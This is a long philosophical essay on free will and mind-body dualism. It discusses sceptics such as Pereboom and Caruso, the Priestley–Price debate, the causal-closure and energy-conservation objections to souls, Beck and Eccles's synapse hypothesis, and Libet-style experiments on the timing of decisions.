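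Pereboom and Caruso think that people could live well without believing in free will. In Pereboom's view, sceptics have to give up resentment and indignation, because these involve the thought that their target basically deserves blame. But if the chairman's friends learn that he has lied to them, they can still be hurt, disappointed and sad about what he has become. They can ask him why he did it and expect him to do better. Pereboom thinks that telling him how they feel can be as effective as anger and is less likely to make him defiant. Pereboom even allows fury when someone is attacking you or your family. He says that we share this fury with bears and that it does not depend on any belief about desert.

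This is an answer to P. F. Strawson, who feared that giving up resentment permanently would leave us treating one another as cases to manage. Disappointment does not have that effect, since we are not disappointed in a broken machine the way we are in a friend. It is less certain that disappointment could replace resentment everywhere. A woman whose husband has betrayed her may feel that his sadness about the harm is not enough, and that he owes her something he deserves to find painful. Pereboom would say that she can want him to understand what he did and make amends without wanting him to suffer for its own sake. Some people in her position will find that this is all they wanted, and others will not.

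Caruso, in *How to Live Well without Free Will* (2026), goes further and argues that we would be better off without belief in free will. He says the belief feeds moral anger and the wish for retribution, and supports stories about merit that make inequality look deserved. He calls his position "optimistic skepticism" and argues that a sceptic can keep morality, love, friendship, creativity and the pursuit of justice. He also argues that seeing people as products of conditions they did not control makes it easier to be humble and compassionate. He rejects fatalism. A sceptic has as much reason as anyone to stop someone from doing harm, though not to make that person suffer because they deserve it.

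The benefits of giving up a belief don't show that it is false, so this part of Caruso's case depends on the arguments about manipulation and chance. It also depends on a prediction that giving up the belief would bring those benefits. Optimists point out that people once expected morality to collapse if belief in God declined, which hasn't happened. That is encouraging, but belief in God and belief in desert may not play the same part in people's lives. A society might find it easier to give up belief in divine punishment than the belief that murderers deserve to be punished.

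Caruso and his opponents can differ little in practice. The physicist Sean Carroll (2026) notes in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, an episode of his podcast, that Caruso does not deny that people make choices, and says that the two of them disagree mostly about what to call things. The same is true of much of the dispute, since compatibilists can accept that nobody made himself from nothing, and sceptics can accept that the chairman weighed his reasons and could have responded to better ones. But they disagree about more than words if the compatibilist believes that the chairman deserves to feel bad even when his feeling bad would help nobody. Caruso denies this, and so would treat the chairman differently.

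## Whether a non-physical mind changes the argument

D'Holbach held that human beings are wholly part of nature, and many people would say he was wrong about this. If the chairman has a soul, they think, the laws that govern his body do not determine whether he lies. In the version of this reply given in the textbook chapter *The problem of free will and determinism*, an immaterial mind "is not subject to the deterministic laws of the physical world", so a person who has one could have acted differently "even if all the same conditions were in place".

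Determinism could be true even if the mind is not physical. A soul beyond the reach of physics might still have laws of its own, and a complete description of the world would have to include souls as well as bodies. This is easy to miss because some definitions of determinism mention only matter. The essay *Determinism and Luck*, for example, ties it to "non-rational, purely physical causes". On that definition, a single soul that influenced a single body would make determinism false, even if the soul's behavior were perfectly regular.

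### Souls and laws in four combinations

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) believed in souls that work like this. He thought a soul has no parts, and that each of its states arises from the one before according to the soul's inner law. Soul and body never influence each other, but God made them so that they always keep in step, like two good clocks. On this view, the chairman's soul decides to lie, and his body, following the laws of motion, says the words at the right moment. (Leibniz was not a dualist in Descartes's sense, because he came to think that bodies too consist of immaterial things.) He called the soul a spiritual automaton, but still thought people were free, because their choices come from within them and other choices are logically possible.

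In 1788, Immanuel Kant compared the freedom of a person whose inner workings were implanted from outside to that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that keeps turning by itself once wound up. According to *Spontaneity and Contingency*, a study of Kant's views on self-determination, it made no difference to him whether those workings were mechanical or psychological, because either way they are not ultimately within the person's control.

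Thomas Reid also believed that the mind is immaterial, but he thought the will was undetermined. In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents*, a chapter of his 1788 book, he defined this liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will", and wrote that a man lacks it if his decisions follow necessarily from something involuntary in the state of his mind. By this definition, neither Leibniz's soul nor d'Holbach's brain has this liberty. Descartes is the more famous dualist who believed in free will, but it is less clear that he thought the will was undetermined, because he wrote that he could be free without being inclined both ways.

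Thomas Hobbes thought that only bodies exist and that everything happens necessarily. Howard (1986), in *Freedom, Determinism and Liberal Religion*, quotes him describing this necessity as "derived from the very beginning of time". Joseph Priestley (1733–1804), the chemist and minister, named Hobbes as the first to understand this doctrine correctly. Priestley was also a materialist and a determinist, but he was a devout Christian. He expected God to raise him from the dead, and he did not think that a soul would survive in the meantime.

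Other philosophers believe in an undetermined will but not in souls. Kane recalls that when he began to work on free will in the mid-1960s, people assumed that a libertarian had to appeal to immaterial minds or something equally mysterious. His own theory relies only on neurons and chance. Van Inwagen, another libertarian, does not believe in souls either, and he published "A Materialist Ontology of the Human Person" in 2007. The correlation between libertarianism and dualism in the PhilPapers Survey therefore does not show that either view requires the other.

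### Priestley and Price

Priestley's friend Richard Price (1723–1791) believed in an immaterial soul and an undetermined will, and Priestley believed in neither. Both were dissenting ministers (Protestants outside the Church of England). In 1778 they published their letters on these questions as *A Free Discussion of the Doctrines of Materialism, and Philosophical Necessity*.

Price and Priestley argued about the soul by asking whether something with parts could think. Price held that a brain is a system of many things, and that a system cannot perceive if none of its parts does. He wrote that an army is nothing more than a multitude of men, and that ignorant men cannot make up a learned society. Priestley answered that a sphere is made of parts that are not spherical. Price replied that being spherical is only a matter of how the parts are arranged, whereas consciousness is not. Priestley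 then pointed out that aqua regia, a mixture of two acids, dissolves gold, though neither acid does so alone. Price had no answer. Priestley admitted that he had "no idea at all" how a brain produces sensation, but he had never known sensation without one.

Tapper (1987), in *Priestley's Metaphysics*, shows that Priestley's argument for necessity did not rely on his materialism. Priestley defined a cause as the earlier circumstances that a certain effect constantly follows. So if a man decides differently, either the circumstances were different or nothing caused the difference. He compared the mind to a pair of scales, which cannot tip towards one of two equal weights because the beam bears the same relation to both. In the same way, he thought, a mind without motives bears the same relation to every possible decision. He told his critic Samuel Horsley that he would accept any distinction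 between moral and physical causes, as long as the mind was subject to some causes and some laws. His argument would therefore apply just as well to a soul.

Price agreed that nobody acts without a motive, but denied that motives make people act. He wrote that crediting an action to a motive is like crediting walking to the eye, which only sees the way, instead of to the feet. He also argued that an undetermined decision does have a cause, the person who makes it: "Does it follow that because I am myself the cause, there is no cause?" Priestley replied that if motives always come before actions, we have as much reason to call them causes as to say that gravity, not the stone itself, makes a stone fall.

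Price then looked for a case without a deciding motive. He might have a reason to go to a certain place, but no reason to prefer either of two roads there. Reid later made the same point about a man who has to pay a shilling and easily picks one out of many. Priestley answered that our states of mind change constantly, and that the motive behind a trivial choice may be too fleeting to remember a moment later. But he had earlier promised to give way if his opponents could produce a single decision made without a motive. As Tapper observes, he was now in effect withdrawing that promise, since he could suppose a forgotten motive behind any decision they produced.

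Priestley asked why the purposes that move a mind should be any less regularly connected to their effects than physical causes are. Price gave no reason, appealing instead to common sense. Calling a cause mental does not show that it leaves its effect open. Price's better reply was that he himself was the cause, but that reply does not require him to be immaterial. Priestley's argument had a weak point too, because his definition of a cause assumed that the same cause always has the same effect. Anyone who accepts probabilistic causes will say that a decision can vary in the same circumstances and still have a cause each time.

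Price did not always sound like a libertarian. He wrote that if we knew a man's heart and temper thoroughly, we would know what he would do without learning it from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price* (2019) suggests that this could be reconciled with the rest of his view, because we may be able to predict an act that nothing determines. For example, Price held that God has the power to do wrong but certainly never will. According to the entry, though, this probably does not apply to human beings who can change their characters by their choices, since they must sometimes act out of character.

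### Rewinding a soul

Priestley's rule about different results helps us work out what a rewind would show about a person with a soul. Suppose the chairman's soul makes his decisions, and God rewinds the evening to the moment before he speaks.

If God restores both the chairman's body and his soul, and the soul follows laws as strict as those Leibniz described, the chairman lies on every replay. The Consequence Argument applies to him too, with one adjustment. It usually starts from the state of the world before there were any people, but his soul may not have existed then. If God created the soul when the chairman was conceived, the argument can start from that moment instead. Other people had some say in how the world was then, but the chairman had none, nor any say in what his soul was like or which laws it would follow. If these facts entail his lie, it is as hard to see how he had a choice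 about it as it would be if he were made of neurons alone. A compatibilist can give the same answers as before, since a soul that follows laws could also recognise reasons and act on them.

If God restores both and the soul is undetermined, the chairman lies on some replays and resigns on others, and the rollback argument applies again. Van Inwagen's *The Powers of Rational Beings* (2009) gives a version that transfers easily to a soul. Jane must confess to John that she lied to him or keep silent. A pulse of current in her brain is approaching a fork. She will confess if it goes left and keep silent if it goes right, and nothing determines which way it goes. Van Inwagen finds it very hard to see how this could be up to Jane, because if she made the pulse go left, its path would no longer be undetermined.

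He sets aside whether Jane is the same thing as her living body, and the puzzle does not depend on the answer. We can replace the pulse with an event in her soul, such as the soul settling on confession. If nothing earlier in her soul or body made it settle that way, it is no easier to see how the outcome was up to her.

A dualist can object that a pulse happens to Jane, while deciding to confess is something she does. This is a reasonable answer, but Kane and Clarke say the same about decisions that take place in a brain.

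God might also restore only the chairman's body. If his soul still remembers the members' anger, he may well resign the second time. This would not prove that he had passed the test, even though his brain was exactly as before, because his soul may have followed strict laws on both occasions, starting from a different state each time. The same could happen with two chess programs that never move at random. If we set up the board again after a game and reset only one program's memory, the next game may go quite differently because the other program still has its record of the first.

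An observer who could see only bodies could not tell this case from that of an undetermined soul, because the replays would vary in both. The textbook's phrase "all the same conditions" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means all the physical conditions, a soul may allow the chairman to act differently under them, but so would anything else that affected his choice and that God had not restored. Incompatibilists want to know whether he could have acted differently with everything the same, including his soul.

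### The character of a soul

Galen Strawson's Basic Argument is that nobody is responsible for what he does because nobody made himself the way he is. This does not depend on the mind being physical. Suppose a chairman lies because his soul is ambitious. He did not choose to have an ambitious soul, so he is no more responsible for the lie than a man who lies because he was born with an ambitious brain. Even if he had been reincarnated and had formed his character in earlier lives, he would have begun the first of them with a character he had not chosen.

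Strawson says that nobody can complete an endless series of choices. A soul that had always existed might have made endlessly many, each shaping the character behind the next, but an example in an essay Leibniz wrote in 1697 suggests why this would not be enough. Suppose that a geometry book has always existed, with each copy made from an earlier one. We can explain every copy by the one before it, but not why there has always been a book of geometry instead of some other book. Similarly, every stage of the chairman's ambition might come from an earlier choice, but he would still not have chosen to have an ambitious history instead of a kind one.

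The dualist does better to deny that ambition belongs to the soul. Price held that a man's self is most properly his reason or conscience, not his passions. Swinburne (2011), in *Dualism and the Determination of Action*, defends a modern view with a similar result. He assumes that the brain ultimately causes our beliefs and desires, which we cannot change at will. Intentions are the possible exception. If a man has no view about which of two restaurants is better, he intends to go to the one he most wants to go to. But when he most wants to do one thing and believes another would be best, the strengths of his desires and beliefs cannot by themselves settle what he will do. Swinburne thinks he may then decide without anything causing him to.

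This would give the soul the act of deciding, the one thing the Basic Argument seems to leave out. But Priestley objected that explaining a decision by the will alone is like saying that the wind blows from the north because the air is moving, when the air moves just as much in a south wind. If the chairman's ambition and scruples both come from his brain, and his soul contributes only the power to decide between them, he would have had that same power if he had resigned, so it does not explain why he lied. A dualist may say that no further explanation is needed, but libertarians who do not believe in souls say the same.

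### Whether only a soul could begin an action

The best argument for bringing in souls does not depend on whether determinism is true. It rests on the idea that a free action has to begin with the person who performs it, and runs as follows:

1. A free action begins with the person. She brings it about, and it is not merely the outcome of what other things do.
2. If a person consists entirely of physical parts, whatever she does is the outcome of what those parts do.
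3. Each part behaves as the laws of nature allow, whether they fix its behaviour or only give it a certain chance, and those laws take no account of anyone's purposes.
4. So if a person consists entirely of physical parts, none of her actions begins with her.
5. Some human actions do begin with the person.
6. So a person does not consist entirely of physical parts, and whatever in her begins her actions is not made of such parts.

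Price's remark about the army supports step 2. If an army takes a town, the soldiers take it, and there is nothing left for the army to do. Even if the particles behave by chance, an outcome that begins with a particle does not begin with the person. This makes the argument stronger than the textbook's, in which a soul is only an escape from deterministic laws.

The argument can also appeal to purposes. An essay from the Independent Institute describes a libertarian choice as an undetermined mental act that we explain by the agent's goal. Naturalists, who believe that nature is all there is, hold that any such explanation must at least depend on a more basic one that mentions no goals. On their view, if the chairman lied to keep his position, that explanation would be true only because of facts about particles, which have no goals. If a soul without parts made the choice, there would be no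 lower level, and the explanation could end with the chairman's goal.

Swinburne adds a reason to doubt that a soul's decisions follow general laws. Mechanics can cover every collision with one formula because all bodies have a few properties, such as mass and velocity, that we can measure on a scale. A belief is defined by its content and its logical connections to other beliefs, not by quantities like these, and hardly any two people share exactly the same one. Swinburne concludes that neuroscientists are very unlikely ever to predict difficult moral decisions with much success. This leaves open the possibility that nothing determines those decisions, but doesn't prove it. On Leibniz's view, each soul follows its own law, which nobody could discover by comparing people, and that law would still determine the soul's decisions.

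A sceptic can accept the first four steps and reject the fifth. Other critics attack the way the argument treats parts and wholes. In his blog post *Thou Art Physics* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people worry about determinism because they picture "me" and "physics" as rival causes of the future, so if physics causes everything, I seem to cause nothing. He compares this to asking whether my hand picks something up or only my fingers, thumb and palm do. We can see that fingers make up a hand, but we can't see that atoms make up a person, so we forget that the person's deliberation is itself a physical process. On his view, being physical takes nothing away from choosing, because weighing options and being tempted really occur and have to consist of something.

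Yudkowsky thinks the same would be true of a soul. If the mind were not in the brain, it would be in something else that was also real and had some order. He calls his position "Requiredism" because he holds that choice and control require determinism, at least in the parts of the world that a person controls. A mind in complete chaos could not make plans or carry them out. That is right about chaos, but laws that give events definite probabilities are not chaos, and Kane's assassins had enough control to be guilty even though chance could have made two of them miss. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly complained that he had not considered whether people might be complex machines with some genuine indeterminism in them.

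Yudkowsky's comparison with a hand is effective against anyone who infers from "her brain did it" that she did not. It is less effective against the dualist, who says that nothing begins with the hand because a hand does nothing except what its fingers, thumb and palm do. An incompatibilist can also accept everything Yudkowsky says about deliberation and still object that the chairman could not have avoided his lie.

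Libertarians who believe in agent causation but not in souls reject step 2. O'Connor holds that when matter is organised in the right way, as it is in a human being, the whole acquires a power to cause decisions that does not reduce to the powers of its parts. Helen Steward similarly thinks that animals, which are wholly physical, can settle what happens to their own bodies. If either is right, a person can begin an action even though every part of her is physical. Priestley's aqua regia would then be a simple example of a whole that can do something none of its ingredients can.

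The dualist has a good reply to this. Aqua regia dissolves gold because of what its ingredients do. Nitric acid strips electrons from the gold, and hydrochloric acid supplies chloride that binds the resulting ions and keeps them in solution. A power to begin actions would have to be different, or step 2 would still be true of it. It would have to have effects that the particles and their laws would not have produced on their own. A libertarian who believes in such a power has already accepted something as surprising as a soul, and has to explain why joining particles together should produce it.

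But the reply does not show that a soul would have the power either. As far as physicists know, an electron has no parts, yet it follows the laws of nature as strictly as anything does. Leibniz's souls have no parts, and everything they do follows from how God made them. So having no parts is not enough to make something originate its own actions. The dualist has to add that a soul has a power to act that no law governs, and a libertarian who thinks that people are animals can say the same about people. The dualist may think the power fits a soul better, since a soul has no particles whose laws might get in the way. But the chairman's tongue and the nerves that move it are made of particles, so a soul that made him resign would still have to act on things that laws already govern.

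## What a soul would have to change in the brain

In 1643 Elisabeth of Bohemia, a princess living in exile in The Hague, wrote to Descartes to ask how a soul can move a body. As she understood it, one thing moves another by pushing it, which requires contact. But Descartes had said that the soul takes up no space, so it seemed unable to touch a body. He replied that we know from experience that soul and body are united, and that it is a mistake to picture the soul's action as one body pushing another. People already think that a stone's heaviness moves it downwards, he wrote, without supposing that the heaviness pushes against its surface. Elisabeth replied that she found it easier to believe that the soul is material than that something immaterial could move a body.

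Her objection has less force today, because we no longer expect to understand how a cause works before we accept that it does. Doctors knew for about seventy years that aspirin relieved pain before anyone found out how. A dualist could argue that the soul also works in a way we don't yet understand, but must still say what it does. When the chairman says he is resigning, his tongue moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerve cells fire, and those cells fire because others did. If his soul made him resign, then somewhere in this series there must be an event in his brain that would not have happened, or would have been less likely, if only physical things had been acting on it.

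### Closure and exclusion

Many philosophers think that no such event ever happens, because they accept the causal closure of the physical. In Jaegwon Kim's version, which Cucu quotes in *Turning the Tables*, you can trace the causes of any physical event as far back as you like and never leave the physical world. David Papineau's version says only that every physical effect has a physical history that is enough to produce it. This leaves room for a soul to be an additional cause of the same effect. Kim's exclusion argument is meant to remove that possibility. Applied to the chairman, it runs roughly as follows:

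1. The chairman's decision to resign causes his tongue to move.
2. Events in his brain are enough to cause the same movement.
3. If one cause is enough to produce an event, nothing separate from it also causes the event, except in unusual cases, as when two assassins' bullets hit a man's heart at the same instant.
4. It is not credible that everything the chairman does on purpose is an unusual case of this kind.
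5. So his decision is not separate from the events in his brain. It is a physical event.

The argument counts against property dualism as well as souls. If the chairman's decision is a non-physical property of his brain, the brain's physical properties alone still seem to cause his tongue to move.

Interactionist dualists, who believe that mind and body affect each other, usually reject step 2 and ask what evidence there is for it. Montero and Papineau answer that by the middle of the twentieth century, physiologists had established that all physical effects have physical causes, even in brains. Cucu disputes this. Neuroscientists know roughly the order of activity before a voluntary movement, from the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, to the motor cortex, the spinal cord and the muscles. But he knows of no research into what makes the first neurons in this sequence fire faster.

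He therefore considers what might cause the firing. Experimenters exclude outside stimuli, and hormones seem too slow. Some cells fire rhythmically without any input, but he believes these exist only in the heart. The proteins that control a neuron's firing might change shape because a stray molecule binds to them, an unusually fast one hits them, or a quantum event disturbs them, but he thinks none of these would happen often enough or in the right pattern. He concludes that the cause is probably not physical.

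This argument moves much too fast, because many neurons fire rhythmically without input, including some in the basal ganglia, where Cucu thinks the sequence starts. His own figures also suggest another source of activity. He says that a neuron can have connections with up to 10,000 others, and that at one kind of junction in frogs, each site spontaneously releases a signalling chemical once every 100 to 1,000 seconds. A neuron receiving signals from 10,000 such sites would get between 10 and 100 spontaneous signals a second, and the number would vary from moment to moment. In reply to a similar suggestion, Cucu says that a brain about to make a voluntary movement differs measurably from one that is not, and that something must explain the difference. He is right, but ordinary fluctuations in a busy network might explain it.

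He is right that nobody has traced a human decision back through the brain and found a physical cause at every step. Dualists can add that a soul might make only slight changes to an already active brain, which physiologists could easily have missed if they were not looking for them. The case for closure is an extrapolation from the physical causes that physiologists have found for nerve impulses, muscle contractions and a great deal else, without ever needing a non-physical one. That is good evidence, but someone with a strong independent reason to believe in souls could reasonably doubt that it settles the matter.

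### Conservation of energy

Leibniz raised a more specific objection, that a soul acting on a body would break the laws of conservation. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, set it out in its modern form:

1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. By physical necessity, energy is conserved in brains.
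3. So non-physical minds do not influence brains.

The second premise means that the amount of energy in a brain changes only when energy flows across the brain's boundary, as it does when blood brings in fuel and carries away heat. Cucu and Pitts compare this with the number of people in a room, which, births and deaths aside, changes only when someone goes through a door. The same rule holds for every region of space, however small.

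Some dualists have tried to reject the first premise. C. D. Broad and others suggested that the mind moves energy from place to place without changing the total. But if energy vanishes from one place and the same amount appears in another without crossing the space between, conservation fails in both places. W. D. Hart suggested that the soul has its own energy, which it can exchange with the body. Cucu and Pitts ask what the exchange rate would be, and how fast a belief would have to change to balance the kinetic energy of a one-gram weight moving at two metres a second.

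E. J. Lowe proposed that the mind acts by slightly altering physical constants in the brain, such as the charge on an electron, and so creates no energy. Cucu and Pitts test this on a very simple physical field, with one value, φ, at each point. A quantity *k*, which is normally constant, helps to determine how the field behaves. If a mind can change *k*, the energy in a small region changes by the amount flowing in or out plus an extra amount per unit of time and space:

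½φ² × (the rate at which *k* changes over time)

The extra amount is zero if *k* stays constant. If *k* changes anywhere the field is not zero, energy appears or disappears there, which Lowe wanted to avoid.

Cucu and Pitts recommend rejecting the second premise instead. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved in a system if its laws have a certain symmetry, which is that they do not change over time. The converse also holds, so a system whose laws do change over time does not conserve energy. A soul that acts on a brain at some moments and not others breaks this symmetry. We should therefore expect energy not to be conserved where souls act, and to be conserved everywhere else. *The Law of the Conservation of Energy is Unwarranted* points out that we have observed conservation only when physical things act on one another.

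This is a good answer to anyone who treats conservation as a law that nothing could break. Noether's theorem does not rule out outside influences, and we can use it to work out what follows if there are any. But the answer helps only someone who already has a reason to believe in souls, as Cucu and Pitts accept. Without such a reason, they say, exempting the brain would be like thinking that energy is conserved everywhere except on Venus. The conservation objection then becomes part of the general case for closure.

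Measuring the energy that people use would not settle the question either. Around 1900 the chemist Wilbur Atwater kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days and found that the energy they took in matched the energy they gave out to within one per cent. A soul's effect on the brain could easily have been too small for him to detect. Changing the shape of a protein takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly what a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP, while the brain uses about 20 joules every second.

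### Beck and Eccles on the synapse

John Eccles, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1963 for his work on how nerve cells communicate, was a dualist. With the physicist Friedrich Beck, he developed the idea that the soul acts at the synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. When an impulse reaches the end of a nerve fibre, a tiny sac called a vesicle may release a chemical transmitter into the gap between the cells. This release, called exocytosis, often fails to happen, so each impulse has only a certain chance of passing on its signal.

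Beck and Eccles proposed in 1992 that an intention works "by momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis in selected cortical areas" (quoted in Closer to Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse*). They thought a quantum event triggered this release of neurotransmitter, and that the mind could therefore influence it without supplying energy. A change at one synapse would make little difference, but Eccles believed each unit of mental life acted on a bundle of neurons with a great many synapses.

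The main difficulty is that the release of a vesicle can be random without the randomness being quantum. Eccles first thought that quantum uncertainty might move the vesicle itself, but soon saw that heat would swamp any such effect. If we know a vesicle's position to within a nanometre, and it weighs about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ kilograms, the uncertainty principle requires its speed to be uncertain by at least about two millionths of a metre per second. Collisions with surrounding molecules give it a typical speed of about a third of a metre per second, some 200,000 times as much.

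Smith (2008), in *Synapses, Quantum Theory and Panpsychism*, argues that later discoveries about the synapse also leave little role for Beck and Eccles's trigger. An impulse opens channels that let calcium into the nerve ending, where it binds to sensor molecules. Each vesicle has about fifteen of these sensors, and it takes four or five calcium ions to activate one. The sensors then act with several other proteins to open a pore. Smith finds it hard to see how a quantum fluctuation could significantly change the outcome. The neuroscientist Peter Clarke similarly argues in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014) that Heisenberg's uncertainty is too small to affect how synapses work.

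Smith's measurements also help to explain why release is so unreliable. For about 300 microseconds, the concentration of calcium around a vesicle rises to between 10 and 25 micromoles per litre, in a region about 200 nanometres across. If the region is a sphere, it contains only 25 to 63 free calcium ions at that concentration. With so few, whether enough of them reach the right places will vary a great deal from one impulse to the next, even if only heat is moving them.

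These objections show that quantum physics leaves no ready-made gap for a soul to use, though they don't rule out that a soul could alter what happens at a synapse. Even if Beck and Eccles were right about the trigger, quantum laws would give neurotransmitter release a definite probability in each physical situation. A mind that increased this probability would violate those laws, even if it added no energy. The effect they propose should therefore be measurable in principle.

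### Counting the difference

Suppose that, according to physics, a certain kind of synapse in a certain state should release transmitter 30 per cent of the time, and that a soul raises this to 35 per cent when its owner decides to speak. Experimenters usually treat a result as significant if luck would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of getting such a result, they would need about this many trials:

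*n* = [1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70) + 0.84 × √(0.35 × 0.65)]² ÷ (0.35 − 0.30)² ≈ 675

The first term in the brackets allows for random variation if there is no soul, and the second allows for it if there is. Without a soul, we would expect about 202 releases in 675 trials, and 226 or more would count as significant. With a soul, we would expect about 236. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more trials, about 16,600 if the soul raised the chance of release only to 31 per cent.

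These numbers are not large, since a synapse can handle hundreds of impulses in a few minutes, but making the trials comparable is hard. Experimenters would have to know that the physical chance of release was 30 per cent each time, although that chance depends on the synapse's recent activity and the chemicals around it. They would also need to know when the soul was acting and in which direction. If it raised the chance to 35 per cent half the time and lowered it to 25 per cent the other half, the average would still be 30. Sorting the trials by what the person decided would not be enough, because a physicalist also expects brain events to differ when decisions do.

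A dualist might say that the soul's choices always fit the physical chances exactly. Then no experiment could detect the soul, however many trials it included. Pereboom calls such a match a wild coincidence. Suppose that 10,000 people could each perform an action that has a 32 per cent physical chance of occurring, as in his example. Physicists would expect between about 3,109 and 3,291 people to perform it in 95 out of 100 such groups. If souls could produce any total from 0 to 10,000 with equal probability, the chance of a total in this range would be less than 2 per cent. The souls' choices would also have to match the physical chances for every other kind of action.

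Souls need not be as unconstrained as that, but something has to keep their choices consistent with the physical probabilities. A soul might settle each outcome while leaving the averages untouched, just as the sender of a well-encrypted message chooses every word although the encrypted text passes statistical tests for randomness. Generative Science is therefore not quite right to complain that consciousness has no apparent function in the brain if it changes no predicted probability. But encrypted messages look random because people design ciphers to make them look that way. If a dualist says that God designed souls to match the statistics, she explains the match by giving up the idea that their choices do not depend on the physical chances.

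Other kinds of dualism predict no difference in the brain. Epiphenomenalists hold that brain events cause mental events, but that mental events never cause anything physical. On this view the chairman feels himself deciding, but the feeling has no effect on what he says. Parallelists such as Leibniz deny that mind and body influence each other. Both views accept that only physical things move the body, so the soul does not move the chairman's tongue, and an experimenter who knew every physical fact about his brain would find exactly what a physicalist expects. Neuroscience therefore cannot refute either view.

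### Libet's clock and later experiments

The best-known experiments on voluntary action tested when people become aware of deciding, not whether their brains depart from physical law. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot move round a clock face. Afterwards the participants reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements.

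On average, the build-up began 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, while participants reported an urge to move only 200 milliseconds before. So the brain seemed to be preparing the movement about a third of a second before they were aware of wanting to make it. Libet wrote that the brain "decides" to start the action, or at least to prepare it, before the person knows. When people had planned their movements, the build-up started about half a second earlier.

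Later researchers tried to predict decisions from brain activity. In a 2008 study by Soon and colleagues, people in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button when they felt the urge. Using activity in two brain regions, the researchers predicted which button people would press several seconds beforehand, with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a 2013 study by Soon and others, which Shepherd (2015) describes in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, people chose whether to add or subtract numbers on a screen, and the researchers predicted the choice up to four seconds beforehand with 59.5 per cent accuracy. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman did better in 2011 with electrodes inside the brain. From the activity of a group of neurons, they predicted an impending decision to move with more than 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before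 the time at which participants said they were aware of it.

Mele (2013), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, thinks that Soon and colleagues probably detected a slight unconscious bias towards one button, not a decision to press it. The 60 per cent accuracy fits this well. Knowing the bias would let you predict ten more presses correctly in every hundred than tossing a coin would, and the person could still press either button. Better equipment may raise the accuracy, as Shepherd points out, but a strong bias would still not be a decision.

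Aaron Schurger and his colleagues reinterpreted the readiness potential in 2012. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down, and they suggested that someone who has agreed to move, but has no reason to choose a particular moment, moves when this drift happens to cross a threshold. Researchers find the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. Since every recording ends with activity high enough to cause a movement, the average slopes upwards towards it. Similarly, if someone studied only the weeks that ended with a river flooding, the river would on average rise for days before the flood, even though it also rose in many other weeks and then fell. On this account, the decision to move happens when the activity crosses the threshold, at about the time people say they felt the urge.

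This explains most of what was puzzling about Libet's result, but it does not apply to Soon's, which did not depend on the readiness potential. Other evidence suggests that the build-up does not commit a person to moving. In 2014 Han-Gue Jo and colleagues asked an experienced meditator to notice an urge to flex and then wait as long as possible. A similar build-up preceded the urge, but the meditator waited up to three seconds before flexing.

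Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, altered the sensations people got from their bodies and found that this did not affect how they acted in a Libet-style task. Another recent experiment, *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, reports that where people direct their attention changes both the brain's preparation and their awareness. If so, the reported time of an urge partly reflects how people attend to it. *The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had consciously decided to flex when they agreed to take part, before any build-up in brain activity began, and only their awareness of exactly when they would flex came late.

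### Whether Libet refuted dualism

Bill Skaggs, a neuroscientist writing on the Brains blog, argues that Libet's result is a "compelling refutation of dualism", although Libet himself thought like a dualist. If the conscious mind operated the brain as a person operates a machine, its decision should come before the brain's response, but Libet found signs of the decision in the brain before the conscious mind had made it. Skaggs thinks there is no puzzle if there is no separate operator. Noticing the position of the spot, which Libet's subjects used to time their decisions, is itself something the brain does, so earlier brain activity must bring it about.

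This argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Interactionist dualists already believe that some brain events have no sufficient physical cause, which is what Skaggs calls a miracle. They can also accept that much brain activity comes before a decision. One of his readers noted that most dualists admit that unconscious brain processing shapes what we see, and could say the same about our urges. Skaggs replied that he had meant only the popular picture of a "ghost in the machine". He would not claim that the result is impossible to reconcile with substance or property dualism, although he thinks this would be difficult for substance dualism.

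The result does count against a simple version of dualism on which the soul begins every voluntary movement from nothing, at the moment we feel ourselves deciding. Few dualists need to hold that. Swinburne thinks a desire to flex one's wrist now is like an itch, with a direct cause in the brain. Participants had no view about which moment was best, so they moved when they felt like it. Swinburne accepts that neuroscientists might one day predict such movements perfectly. Mele likewise compares these movements to taking one of several identical tins of soup from a shelf. Someone tempted to cheat on her taxes has reasons on both sides and usually thinks about them, so we can't assume she decides in the same way.

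Another conclusion some people draw from Libet is that conscious intentions have no effect because earlier brain events cause them. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, answers that an intention can have causes and still have effects, just as lighting a fuse causes it to burn and the burning helps to cause the explosion. He adds that no experiment could show whether a conscious intention does anything beyond what its physical counterpart in the brain does, because nobody can separate the two to test each on its own.

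Swinburne has a further argument that intentions must often cause movements. Libet knew when his participants felt an urge only because they told him, and their reports were evidence of this only if an intention to tell the truth caused them. So anyone who uses these reports to show that intentions never cause movements undermines their own evidence. This is a good argument against the epiphenomenalist. It does not help the dualist against a physicalist who thinks that an intention is a brain event, since the physicalist can agree that the participants' intentions caused their reports.

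### Predicting hard decisions

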